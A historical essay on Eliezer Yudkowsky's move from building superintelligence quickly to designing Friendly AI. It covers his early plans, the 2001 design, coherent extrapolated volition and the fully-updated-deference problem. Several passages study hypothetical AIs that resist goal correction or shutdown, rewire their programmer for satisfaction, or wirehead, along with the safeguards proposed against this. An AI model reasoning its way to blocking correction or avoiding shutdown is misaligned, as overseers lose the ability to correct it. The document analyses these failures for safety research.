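# Eliezer Yudkowsky's turn to Friendly AI, from building AI quickly to making it safe (1996–2008)

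## Background: the early aim of building AI as soon as possible

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 11 September 1979) is an American writer on artificial intelligence, best known for arguing that a machine much more intelligent than people would by default destroy what they value. In the late 1990s, however, he expected such a machine to be moral and wanted it built as soon as possible. By 2008 he had changed his mind. The Singularity Institute, which he co-founded in 2000 to build the machine, changed its position with him. Renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, it now argues on its history page for stopping AI development until someone has solved the alignment problem, which is the problem of making an AI's aims safe for people.

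Yudkowsky started out on the internet mailing lists of the 1990s. The most important belonged to the Extropians, a group of libertarian technology enthusiasts whose members included the economist Robin Hanson, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. Most of them were transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to exceed the limits of human biology. They often discussed the Singularity, a term they took from the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) expected "the imminent creation by technology of entities with greater-than-human intelligence" and thought the change would be comparable to the rise of human life on Earth.

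A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human at reaching goals. Yudkowsky often called such a mind a "Power" in his early writing. A seed AI is an AI designed to improve its own design, then use each improvement to make the next. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 called the resulting runaway an "intelligence explosion", as Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues recount in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. A hard takeoff is a runaway that takes an AI from roughly human ability to superintelligence within weeks or hours. Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's name for an AI that benefits people, does not harm them, and stays that way as it grows more capable. The term became central to his work only at the end of this period.

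### The first writings, 1996–1999

Yudkowsky was seventeen when he announced "Staring into the Singularity" to the lists on 18 November 1996. Yudkowsky (1996), *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, describes the essay as being about how incomprehensible beings smarter than humans would be. Its "Interim Meaning Of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!"

Its opening lines, which the blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* reprints, give the argument for a sudden takeoff. Computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once AIs running on the computers do that work, the two years are measured in the AIs' subjective time, so each doubling of speed halves the calendar time needed for the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, in which time the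 number of doublings has no limit. This oversimplifies technical progress, because it assumes that only thinking speed holds research back and ignores the limits set by factories and experiments. The more careful version concerns software. *Human AI to superhuman (Re: Max More)*, a mailing-list post of September 1998, describes a loop in which a more intelligent AI optimises its own code better and so becomes more intelligent again. It also allows that the loop might stall almost anywhere if the computer lacked raw power.

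That post came out of an organised debate, Robin Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen invited commentators wrote on Vinge's idea, Vinge replied, and from 6 to 20 September 1998 anyone could join in on the Extropians list. Yudkowsky's contribution included a design, released in *SITE: Coding A Transhuman AI (temp)* (Yudkowsky, 1998). The text was "about halfway complete at 210K" and had the alternative title "How to Build a Power in 3 Easy Steps and 35 Hard Steps". Its contents list covers modules for particular domains, self-awareness and goals, and ends with a section headed "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws", a reference to Isaac Asimov's fictional robots, which have built-in rules against harming people.

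Yudkowsky thought such rules were the danger. His directive was never to let arbitrary, illogical or untruthful goals into the AI. The novelist Damien Broderick objected that no limited mortal can know in advance what another intelligence will regard as arbitrary. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Re: AI Prime Directive*, conceded that the rule might be unachievable but said it would be suicidal to put in whatever coercions people liked instead. He offered a blunter wording: no coercions, no lies, check the goal reasoning three times, make sure the AI knows that it is fallible, and otherwise "let the AI make up its own bloody mind". He was therefore already considering the AI's goals in 1998, but he thought that a mind free to reason well would find the right ones and that human interference was the most likely way to spoil it.

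By June 1999, Yudkowsky had barely begun building the AI. When asked that month whether he had started, Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, called the AI his life goal and said it needed massive hardware, open-source volunteers able to write a new kind of software, and the will of the computing community. He was working on a programming language for what he called scalable software, meaning programs that get better, not merely faster, with more computing power.

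### *The Plan to Singularity*

On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky published his full plan. He announced it in Yudkowsky (2000), *SITE: The Plan to Singularity*, writing, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010."

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) set the goal of creating a single smarter-than-human mind, or "transhuman", strong enough to head off disaster and carry history forward. He defined failure as any event that sterilised the Earth. He thought a mind was too complex for any one project to write, so he planned to publish the core architecture, Aicore, as open source and let volunteers test and extend it as they had Linux. He expected companies to adopt it because an AI that helped to debug programs would cut the cost of writing software, and information technology then made up half of all capital spending in the United States. An industry would grow up around the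 tool and supply programmers, money and computing power. Eventually, a seed AI would run on rented supercomputers. A new nonprofit would coordinate the effort. He estimated that starting would cost about $100,000, and that it would take $300,000 on hand to be sure of lasting three years.

He took Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had produced original results in game-playing and chip design, as proof that a program could get part of the way there. He hoped governments would not notice, but he wanted supporters to be ready to fight attempts to regulate AI, and to evade the regulations if they lost.

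In the *Plan*, 2010 is a deadline rather than a forecast of when AI would arrive. Yudkowsky said that 2010 was "not the most likely date". He derived the deadline from guesses about when each technology on a list would arrive if progress continued at its current pace and no other technology on the list came first.

| Technology | Yudkowsky's estimate in 2000, without intervention |
|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | 2010 or earlier (moved up from 2012) |
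| Adults with brains re-engineered for greater rationality | 2015 |
| AI | 2020 |
| Headbands that link mind and computer | 2020 |
| People with brains enhanced from childhood begin to contribute | 2030 |
| Uploading (copying a human mind into a computer) | 2040 |
| Ubiquitous uploading | 2060 |

He gave nanotechnology a 95 per cent chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, and a 65 per cent chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015. Elsewhere in the document he feared that the true deadline might be nearer 2005. The first and third rows show that, without intervention, he expected nanotechnology to arrive about ten years before AI. His plan was meant to close that gap. He chose AI over uploading because uploading's thirty-year gap looked hopeless, and because money and effort could speed up AI more easily.

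### Why speed looked like the safe choice

Yudkowsky used "nanotechnology" to mean machines that build things molecule by molecule, including weapons and copies of themselves, as Drexler had described in *Engines of Creation*. He took seriously the risk of grey goo, an accident in which self-copying machines run out of control, but thought deliberate "nanowar" far more likely and far more deadly. He pictured powerful organisations racing to develop military uses and exploiting them at once through blackmail or attack, while individuals inside and outside those organisations tried to seize control. He argued that nanoweapons lack the built-in limitations of nuclear weapons, which had helped to keep the Cold War from becoming open war. He expected this to end in the destruction of the world if nothing intervened, though he admitted that he found the steps leading there hard to visualise.

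Given that threat, Yudkowsky compared technologies by multiplying the value of each possible future by its probability under a given action, then adding the results. He illustrated this with one action that leaves the probability of nanowar at 30 per cent and of the Singularity at 50 per cent, and another that leaves them at 20 and 45 per cent. The second action is better if the harm of nanowar, measured against a future with neither, is more than half as large as the benefit of the Singularity. He said that in practice he never did the arithmetic and looked only for large shifts in probability. He wrote that humanity could not "afford to be picky, at all, about what kind of Singularity we get." He argued that even someone who believed that minds which began as human would be nicer than minds which began as AI should not obstruct AI, because infighting would delay both and make nanowar more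 likely.

Yudkowsky (2000), in *The Singularitarian Principles*, rejected the alternative of trying to slow nanotechnology down. He argued that a ban in the democracies would leave the technology to rogue states or terrorists. For everyone who feared nanotechnology and loved AI, there was probably someone who felt the opposite, and if each side sabotaged the other, less far-sighted people would end up in charge. Regulation of one technology would also spread to the rest. He did not trust himself, or any human, to know which research was safe to suppress, since nanotechnology might be necessary for the AI's hardware. He also objected to delay itself because, by his count, 150,000 people died every day.

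Yudkowsky also didn't think that delay could change the options. "Sooner or later, someone will create either a superweapon or a superintelligence," he wrote, and people could choose only which came first. He preferred the superintelligence because "at least intelligence can have conscience". His case for speed depended on this claim. If a hastily built superintelligence were as likely to kill everyone as nanowar, building it first would save nobody, and the ten years the plan hoped to gain would be lost instead. He gave dates and percentages for his timing estimates, but he had little more than an intuition about minds to support this claim.

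He had already begun to doubt part of it. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, a post of 7 September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) recalled reading Vinge and thinking "I now know how I will be spending the rest of my life." He had then been certain that the Powers would be ethical, and that he would therefore survive and become one. Two years later he was still certain they would be ethical, but no longer certain he would survive, because an ethical superintelligence might take people apart for their atoms for the sake of efficiency. He wrote that his dedication was "fairly unaffected" as the probabilities of these outcomes varied between 0 and 90 per cent, since every generation dies anyway and humanity might die giving birth to something greater. He had considered that AI might kill everyone, and went ahead because he trusted a superintelligence to be right even about that.

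### The Singularity Institute

In September 1999 Yudkowsky, in *History of ExI and Foresight?*, asked his list how two existing futurist nonprofits had found their founders and funders. He was reluctant to run one himself and wrote in the *Plan* that he lacked the personality for it. The founders, when it came to it, were Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Yudkowsky, and the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* gives the date as 27 July 2000. (LessWrong, the discussion site he later co-founded, has 2001 in its profile of him, which cannot be right: he was signing posts as the Institute's research fellow by September 2000.)

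The *Plan* became outdated soon after the new organisation was founded. In May Yudkowsky (2000) had released a rewritten design, declaring in *SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a* that "The theory of general intelligence has arrived." He now believed that a small private team might manage a seed AI with far fewer resources. By September he had marked large parts of the *Plan* obsolete, dropping the open-source strategy and suggesting that the AI industry might be unnecessary. The aim did not change. When the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More asked whether the Institute meant to research the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system", Yudkowsky (2000) replied on 3 September, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence."

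Timelines reports that the Institute's tax returns for its first years gave its purpose as to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". MIRI today describes the founding goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI", with no mention of friendliness. The two descriptions are compatible but differ in emphasis. A charity files its return after the year it covers, so the word "Friendly" may not date from July 2000, but it was in use by the following spring. *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (Yudkowsky, 2001) announced the Institute's charitable status on 8 April 2001. A longer version, the Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, quotes Yudkowsky as saying that the Institute was analysing Friendly AI, which he glossed as "goal architectures for benevolence", and starting to promote it to other AI projects. The long-term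 purpose was still to design, develop and teach the seed AI that would become the first transhuman AI.

### Dated documents and later recollections

Mailing-list posts are the most reliable evidence for these years because the archives preserve their wording and date. The long web documents are less reliable because Yudkowsky revised them in place. The surviving *Plan*, for example, is version 1.0.10, last modified on 25 April 2001. One commenter on LessWrong's *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* noticed that the supposedly 1996 text of "Staring into the Singularity" mentions the Singularity Institute, and another could find no copy older than 2000.

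The title page of the *Principles* gives the date 1 January 2000, but in October of that year Yudkowsky (2000) said in *Re: v2.5 vs v3.0* that the document needed revision. The surviving text dates from 19 April 2001, one day after the first release of his design for a Friendly AI. In it he writes that he was once sure "superintelligent meant super-ethical", and that Friendly AI has since made things "a bit more complicated". A reader who trusted the title page would date that doubt more than a year too early.

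The posts mostly leave out Yudkowsky's reasons for his early beliefs, which appear instead in recollections. The fullest of these are his 2008 essays, in which he traces his early confidence to mistakes in his own thinking. He wrote them after he had changed his mind, hoping to help readers avoid the same mistakes, so they are better evidence of how he had come to judge his younger self than of what he thought in 1996.

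## The 2001 design: "Creating Friendly AI"

In September 2000 Yudkowsky paused work on "Coding a Transhuman AI", his design for a seed AI, to write what he expected to be a small subpaper on making the AI benevolent. The subpaper took eight months. When he circulated it for comment on 18 April 2001, it was 740 kilobytes, compared with 360 for the rest of the design (Yudkowsky, 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*). In May he made it a separate document, and on 15 June he launched it as *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), which is 278 pages long in MIRI's later edition.

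"Creating Friendly AI" is good evidence of what Yudkowsky thought a safe AI would need. It can't show that the design works, because he had not started coding the AI and had nothing to test it on. According to its version history, the document grew from 187 kilobytes in January 2001 to 744 on 9 April, so most of the argument dates from that winter and spring.

Yudkowsky designed Friendly AI for the worst case. He assumed that the AI would undergo a hard takeoff and have its own nanotechnology, that no one would be able to shut down a faulty first version, and that the programmers would make fundamental philosophical errors. In 1998 he had wanted to keep human goals out of the AI because he feared they would spoil it, but by 2001 he thought an unFriendly superintelligence loose on the internet would be a total loss for humanity.

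He had also come to see a danger in Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that had encouraged him in the *Plan*. He now pointed out that when Lenat switched it on, the only safeguard was that a hard takeoff happened to be impossible. Manhattan Project physicists had calculated whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and reportedly put the chance at three in a million. As far as Yudkowsky knew, nobody had considered Eurisko a risk.

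### Content, acquisition and structure

Yudkowsky split the task of creating a Friendly AI into content (making a given decision correctly), acquisition (learning what Friendliness requires) and structure (wanting to learn it). For content he used "volition-based Friendliness", an answer he expected to improve on, under which the AI should not cause anyone pain, death or alteration against their will, and should try to fulfil people's requests.

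"Creating Friendly AI" put structure first because programmers were nearly certain to make mistakes, and an AI that can learn will correct errors in its content only if it wants to. Acquisition was probably the harder problem in absolute terms, but anyone who built an AI clever enough to be dangerous would already have solved most of it, since learning about Friendliness resembles learning about anything else. Ordinary AI research would not, however, make the AI want to correct its errors.

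### Goals as hypotheses

In this design, a supergoal is something the AI wants for its own sake, and a subgoal is something it wants only because it leads to a supergoal. Suppose an AI is certain of its supergoals G1, G2 and G3, and the programmers decide that G3 was a mistake and try to remove it. If the AI blocks the removal, its future self will pursue all three goals. If it allows the removal, its future self will pursue only G1 and G2. The first future meets more of its current supergoals, so the AI blocks the removal. It needs no malice or survival instinct to do this, because it judges the change by the goals it has at the time.

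Subgoals don't have this problem. An AI that pursues a subgoal because it expects G1 to follow will drop the subgoal if it learns that G1 won't follow, and it has reason to find this out. Yudkowsky proposed making supergoals open to correction in the same way. Under external reference semantics, the AI treats its supergoals as uncertain hypotheses about Friendliness, which lies outside the AI, and treats the programmers' statements as evidence about Friendliness.

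Yudkowsky wanted the AI to pursue Friendliness itself and to treat the description in its memory as only the best current account of it. An AI that pursued whatever its memory labeled "Friendliness" could succeed by rewriting the entry to something easy, a failure he called wireheading. If it instead pursued the specific description stored there, it would defend that description against changes by its programmers as well as against accidents.

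In his worked example, the AI considers an act X and imagines 100,000 possible worlds. X is Friendly in 90,000 of them.

| What the programmer says about X | Worlds where X is Friendly | Worlds where X is unFriendly | What the AI then believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Friendly" | 72,000 | 100 | 99.86% that X is Friendly |
| "unFriendly" | 9 | 9,000 | 99.90% that X is unFriendly |
| Nothing | 17,991 | 900 | 95.24% that X is Friendly |

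If the programmer calls X Friendly, X is Friendly in 72,000 of the 72,100 worlds that remain possible, so the AI's confidence rises from 90 to 99.86 per cent. If the programmer calls X unFriendly, the AI reverses its opinion. Silence also counts slightly in favour of X, because the programmer would probably have objected to a bad act.

These results depend on the error rates that the AI assumes. Here it expects programmers to mislabel a Friendly act once in 10,000 times and an unFriendly one once in 100. At first it would know those rates only from the programmers themselves. Yudkowsky accepted this circularity but saw that it limited how far the AI could trust its programmers. If the AI's own reading about human nature led it to see a 0.2 per cent chance that they were vastly overconfident, nothing they said could make it more than 99.8 per cent confident in a belief. If it caught them in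 a deliberate lie about something basic, it might discard nearly everything they had taught it.

Uncertainty about the goal also gives the AI a reason to keep listening to its programmers. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of fitting the current description of Friendliness, and the description has a 90 per cent chance of being right, then the plan has at least a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent chance of being Friendly, since it might also be Friendly by luck if the description is wrong. In most choices, doubt about the description makes no difference because it lowers every option's chance of being Friendly by the same proportion. It matters when an option would cut the AI off from its programmers, because the AI would then lose its chance to find out what the description leaves out.

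Yudkowsky warned that attaching probabilities to goals is not enough. If certain signals simply raise or lower the probabilities, the AI has a set of adjustable weights, and its real goal is likely to become controlling those signals.

### The causes behind human judgments

An AI with only external reference semantics would know that its programmers had answers but not where the answers came from. Shaper/anchor semantics would let it learn their causes. A shaper is anything that helps produce a moral judgment, such as the principle of equality or the deeper expectation that unequal treatment needs a reason. People asked to give half weight to requests from anyone whose surname ends in "p" will refuse at once because they see no reason for it. An AI that had learned to expect a reason for unequal treatment could refuse too, even if it had never encountered the case.

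An anchor marks a judgment whose causes nobody fully knows. When a programmer says that something seems wrong but can't say why, the AI treats the remark as a pointer to its causes in her mind and tries to find them. This allows it to repair her reasoning. If she approves of an act because she holds a sound principle and a false belief, the AI can keep the principle, correct the belief and reach a different verdict.

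Yudkowsky used the same idea to explain what Friendliness ultimately was. He divided a person into features that all humans share, abilities that vary along a bell curve, and personal beliefs and memories. He wanted the AI to ground its morality in the shared features and the abilities, and leave out its programmers' personal opinions. If it superimposed the shared tendencies of all humanity, selfish wishes would mostly cancel out, because each favours a different person, while altruistic ones would reinforce each other like the light in a laser. This image did not provide a procedure, and in 2004 he replaced it with coherent extrapolated volition.

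Causal validity semantics extends the search for mistakes to the AI's own design. If an AI means to type "friendly" and a stray keystroke gives "frqendly", it deletes the "q" because it never planned to type that letter. It should treat its own code the same way. Where a bug or a bad theory made the code differ from what the programmers intended, the AI should rewrite it as they should have written it. If the programmers came to regret causal validity semantics itself, they could say so and, ideally, the AI would remove it.

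The underlying rule is that an effect cannot be more valid than its cause. Yudkowsky saw that this rule has no stopping point. If the AI's purpose is traced back through its programmers to evolution and the Big Bang, something valid must at some point have come from something that was not. An objective morality would solve the problem, and he wrote that he had spent "at least one or two years" acting entirely on the possibility that one existed, before switching back to altruism. Because he wrote this in 2001, it is stronger evidence than his 2008 essays that his old confidence had already weakened by then. He still gave objective morality a probability above zero and said he would take it if he could get it. His own solution was to have the AI use its whole philosophy to judge each part, though he admitted that he was "slightly shaky" on the details.

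### The "Love thy mommy and daddy" dialogues

Yudkowsky illustrated the need for these mechanisms with four short dialogues. In each, a programmer tells the AI to love its mommy and daddy, and the AI first plans to turn the universe into copies of the programmer.

The first AI has fixed supergoals. When the programmer protests that he meant something else, it answers that revising its goals would make the copies less likely, which is the G3 calculation again. An obvious patch is to add a higher goal of making the programmer satisfied with the goal system. The AI then gives up the copies and proposes to rewire his brain for maximum satisfaction.

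The third AI has causal validity semantics. It understands that the programmer's words matter because they usually approximate what a sane person in his position would want, so it neither ignores his correction nor tampers with his brain. It agrees to revise its goals, but it has already transformed the Midwest while they were talking.

In the last dialogue, Yudkowsky gives the AI better-integrated external reference semantics and two further safeguards. Ethical injunctions are standing cautions based on the AI's knowledge that it can make mistakes. In wisdom tournaments, the AI simulates stupider and more biased versions of itself to learn how it might go wrong. The AI now remembers that it has misread its goals before and judges a ten-second delay to be much less bad than accidentally obliterating the Midwest, so it checks with the programmer first.

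No dialogue shows shaper/anchor semantics on its own, although the third AI needs something like it to work out what a sane programmer wants. The last two AIs differ in caution, which matters because an AI can accept every correction and still do terrible damage before the correction arrives.

### The Bayesian Boundary and fully updated deference

The cautious AI asks its programmers questions because their answers give it information. Yudkowsky saw that this would not last, because a growing AI would eventually cross what he called the Bayesian Boundary. At that point, it would understand people well enough to anticipate anything its programmers might say, so their words would give it no new information. If the AI had only external reference semantics by then, a flaw in its structure could not be repaired, so he wanted the other layers in place while people could still change the AI from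 outside. An AI with a sound structure would follow the instruction that its programmers would have given for good reasons, whether or not they gave it.

To gain time before the Boundary, Yudkowsky proposed counting the AI's improvements to itself. An AI that normally made 1,000 a day would stop improving itself and call the programmers once it had made 50,000 that they had not checked. At 51,000 it would save its state and shut down. If it had not done so by 51,050, a separate piece of code would shut it down. He thought no sensible goal system would accept a permanent delay.

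Years later, the same difficulty became an objection to the work of CHAI, Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley. CHAI favours AIs that are uncertain what people want and learn it from their behaviour. According to Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Yudkowsky's institute raised the objection to try to convince CHAI that this approach won't work.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* gives the argument in full. An AI believes that one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, correctly measures how good an outcome is, and gives each a probability of one third. It begins to pursue U₁, sees its programmers heading for the off switch and concludes that U₁ is wrong. That leaves U₂ and U₃ at 50 per cent each. The AI can pursue a compromise between them, or it can shut down and leave matters to the humans, who it believes know the right answer.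 It prefers to shut down when

½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(h₂) + ½U₃(h₃)

Here c is the outcome of the AI's best compromise, h₂ is what the humans would achieve if U₂ were correct, and h₃ is what they would achieve if U₃ were. Suppose the compromise would score 40 on either measure and the humans would score 60 on the correct one. The AI then accepts shutdown, even if it is far more capable than the humans, because they know something it doesn't.

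But the AI could also avoid shutdown, study the humans until it knows which function is correct, and then pursue that one. If it would score 90 that way, it has no reason to settle for 60. It may resist shutdown before it has learned anything, because it can foresee that it will learn. Designing the AI to find human behaviour uninformative does not help, since it would then have no reason to think the humans know better.

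If the AI learns the right values, its refusal to defer does little harm. Arbital grants that with a reliable way to ensure this, the whole problem would reduce to building that AI. The danger is an AI that learns the wrong values. Astral Codex Ten imagines one that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It would welcome advice about the colour, which it is unsure of, but if it had no hypothesis under which the paperclips themselves were a mistake, protesting about them would be useless.

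Both arguments start from the fact that deference based on uncertainty ends when people have nothing left to teach the AI. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected most of his safeguards to break down past the Boundary, but this didn't alarm him because an AI with the right structure would no longer need them. The later argument concerns the case where the structure is wrong. According to Arbital, the AI would have to believe that its own way of learning values is flawed, even after taking all the evidence into account. Arbital leaves open how to build such an AI. Yudkowsky tried to describe one in words with causal validity semantics, but he had no mathematics for it.

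Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have kept goal uncertainty but attached conditions to it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) still has the AI start out uncertain of people's preferences and learn them from behaviour. *The Veto Variable* (2026) accepts that an AI unsure of its objective gains by keeping its off switch, as in the off-switch game modelled by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others, but only under that model's conditions. It also cites Carey's finding that an AI with a wrong prior about human values or rationality can still resist correction, which is close to the Arbital objection. Paul Christiano's alternative is to reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown during training, which might make correctability a stable disposition. The work on uncertainty leaves much of the objection standing, because uncertainty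 keeps an AI correctable only while its starting assumptions about people are roughly right. The 2001 design had the same requirement.

### Hibbard's critique

In 2003 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected that the design left out politics. He argued that the most powerful AIs would belong to corporations, which would give them the goal of profit, and to governments, which would give them the goal of political and military power. He thought only a public movement and a government agency that monitored AI development could prevent this. He also complained that the Institute's guidelines used words such as "valid" and "mistaken" without rigorous definitions. Because only a superintelligence could work out what all human minds have in common, he argued, the programmers would be free to choose the values that guided the AI until then. He also thought that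 intelligence needed reinforcement learning as well as Bayesian reasoning.

Yudkowsky replied on 10 May 2003 and conceded the point about definitions, writing that "CFAI [Creating Friendly AI] is confessedly incomplete." He said a working theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information, and computations the AI knew how to perform. He agreed that it would also need to specify how to teach the AI, and added that a young Friendly AI should not be meddling in the real world at all. He maintained his position on reinforcement learning, which he said emerges from Bayesian reasoning.

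On politics, he answered that there was "nothing to fight over." He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could give it values that represented all humanity, while anyone who did not would destroy the world by accident, whatever values they had in mind. This does not rule out someone who has the skill and uses it selfishly; Yudkowsky said only that he found such a person hard to believe in. He also rejected six assumptions he saw behind Hibbard's proposal, including that AIs would improve gradually and at roughly the same rate, and that officials could tell from a design whether it was safe. He allowed that the question might be ordinary politics for AIs that were not capable of a hard takeoff, so Hibbard's case is much stronger if progress is gradual.

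Yudkowsky also became less confident. In 2001 he wrote that the point of structural Friendliness was to tolerate "ludicrous amounts of programmer error". In 2003 he said that no guidelines he could write would make a project safe unless the researcher understood enough to have written them from scratch.

### Policy: build it first

The policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI* treats AI as an existential risk, meaning one that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Yudkowsky warned readers against choosing a policy because it might avoid such risks altogether. A policy with a 5 per cent chance of avoiding all danger and a 95 per cent chance of facing a 90 per cent risk of extinction carries a total risk of about 86 per cent, far worse than knowingly accepting a risk of 20 per cent.

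Yudkowsky opposed regulation because he expected a committee or Congress to enforce whatever sounded safest, probably unbreakable laws like Asimov's. He also thought inspectors could not check what mattered most, such as whether the programmers had been honest with the AI. He opposed relinquishment, the policy of not developing a dangerous technology at all, which the computer scientist Bill Joy had advocated in *Wired* in 2000. Yudkowsky argued that it required a unity humanity did not have, and suggested that its supporters try it on nuclear weapons first. A failed attempt would also hand the lead to less careful groups, the same drawback he had seen in a ban on nanotechnology.

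Yudkowsky argued that computers would keep getting faster, which would make AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier. With enough computing power, people might produce an AI they did not understand. Delay therefore added to the danger, so he wanted Friendly AI to arrive soon after AI first became feasible. He still wanted it before nanotechnology, because a Friendly AI would help with nanotechnology's dangers more than safe nanotechnology would help with AI's. He recommended "selective support", which meant choosing the technology that ought to come first and speeding it up.

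This policy assumed that a careful project could keep pace with a careless one. Yudkowsky thought so because he expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as many programmer-hours as the rest of the AI. He based this estimate on a theory that he called incomplete two years later. If Friendliness takes as much work as the rest, a project that skips it will probably finish first, and speeding up the whole field makes that problem worse. By 2001 he no longer believed that a superintelligence would be good regardless of its design. He treated its goodness as an engineering problem, which he expected to solve while building the AI as soon as he could.

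## The published arguments of 2004 and 2008: what an AI should want, and why it may go wrong

After "Creating Friendly AI", Yudkowsky proposed a goal for a superintelligence in a 2004 essay. In a book chapter drafted in 2006 and published in 2008, he explained to readers outside his circle why an AI with a badly specified goal could kill everyone. Both texts are good evidence of what he believed when he wrote them, but he says little in either about how he changed his mind.

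### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) divided Friendly AI into three problems. One is to keep a goal stable while the AI rewrites itself, which Yudkowsky thought relatively straightforward in theory. Another is to choose something good for the AI to do. The last, which he called "the hard part", is to specify a goal that doesn't automatically wipe out humanity. An AI built to have its reward button pressed might fill the solar system with ever-larger computer records of its total reward. One trained to make people smile might fill it with tiny smiley faces.

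Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) answers only the question of what good thing the AI should do. Yudkowsky felt obliged to say what he would do if he solved the harder problems, but he feared that people would enjoy arguing about goals too much to work on anything else. He therefore banned speculation about CEV's results from his mailing list, SL4, except by donors to the Singularity Institute, who could argue for 48 hours if they gave ten dollars.

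A person's volition is what he really wants, which may differ from what he asks for. Suppose Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses that it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but leave him disappointed. His volition is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

If Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is what code a Friendly AI should contain, the extrapolation is much longer. He would need years of education to answer, and his answer might depend on how those years went. Yet some of his present wishes already apply. He would not want an AI to cover the solar system in paperclips, even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is.

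CEV extends this to all of humanity. The AI would predict what people would decide if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up farther together. It would then act where those decisions agreed. The wish to be a better person matters when someone's motives conflict. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. His real motive is hatred, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

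Yudkowsky suggested three rough measures of how far an AI could rely on such predictions:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. There might be a 30 per cent chance that you will want a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can know today.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. You might not want the banana if you got it, and complain if you didn't.
- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to you as you are now. At short distance you would readily agree, at medium distance you would need long education and argument first, and at long distance you would find the wish incomprehensible.

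When people disagreed, the AI would consider how strong and clear their wishes were, as well as how many people held them. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, because ruling out one narrow set of futures leaves all the others open, while steering towards one narrow set gives up the rest. Spread, muddle and distance would therefore weaken a "yes" faster than a "no". Yudkowsky imagined an 80 per cent chance that people's far-future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive today can understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

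### A first step rather than a final arrangement

Yudkowsky called CEV an "initial dynamic", meaning the procedure the AI runs first, to find out what humanity would want built. The answer might be a better way of extrapolating volition, a constitution, or something that is not an AI at all, and it would then replace the first procedure. The programmers would need a starting point good enough to answer the question, but they would not have to get everything right. In 2001 he had relied on external reference semantics to let people correct an AI's goals, and CEV was a new attempt to say what the AI should be corrected towards.

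This is also why he rejected the simpler idea of granting each person a separate wish. A collective procedure could give power to individuals, but separate procedures for each person could never change the rules for how they interact, so the programmers' mistakes in those rules would be permanent.

Yudkowsky declared the essay obsolete two days after writing it. He had confused CEV as a first step with CEV as a "Nice Place to Live", and he no longer put the rules about agreement and influence, including the higher standard for "yes", at the core of the first step. If every change needed broad agreement, people might never agree enough to replace the programmers' rules with better ones. He now thought that a sufficiently strong win should be able to rewrite the procedure entirely, though the old rules might still suit a world that people lived in afterwards. He left the correction in the published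 text and added that he might scrap CEV altogether in 2005.

In a further correction on SL4 on 12 June 2004, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI should ask what extrapolated humanity would decide, a broader question than what humanity would want. A fixed goal of satisfying human preferences would bring back the problem from his 2001 dialogues of an AI that rewires people to be satisfied. He wanted the AI to treat its own decisions as an approximation of humanity's, so that humanity's judgment would also apply to the AI's code. He admitted he did not know how to define this formally.

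### Objections to CEV

The most obvious objection is that people's wishes may not converge. Yudkowsky expected better knowledge and clearer thinking to remove many disagreements. He also reused his 2001 laser comparison, replacing selfishness with hatred. If people's wishes still did not converge, the AI was to report that humanity wanted nothing coherent and shut down safely. The programmers could then try another reasonable definition of "want", but he suggested a limit of about three attempts, because someone who tried sixteen would be choosing the answer themselves.

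People could also agree on something terrible. Yudkowsky considered a world in which 80 per cent of people are selfish even after extrapolation. They might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, because the rule would not harm the voters themselves. He called this "a real possibility" but refused to forbid it in advance, because a programmer who wrote in a list of rights would be imposing his own morality on everyone, and Yudkowsky expected to get at least three rights in ten wrong. He would allow at most a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no. Even this safeguard could block a good future, since a judge from 1800 might well have vetoed the year 2000.

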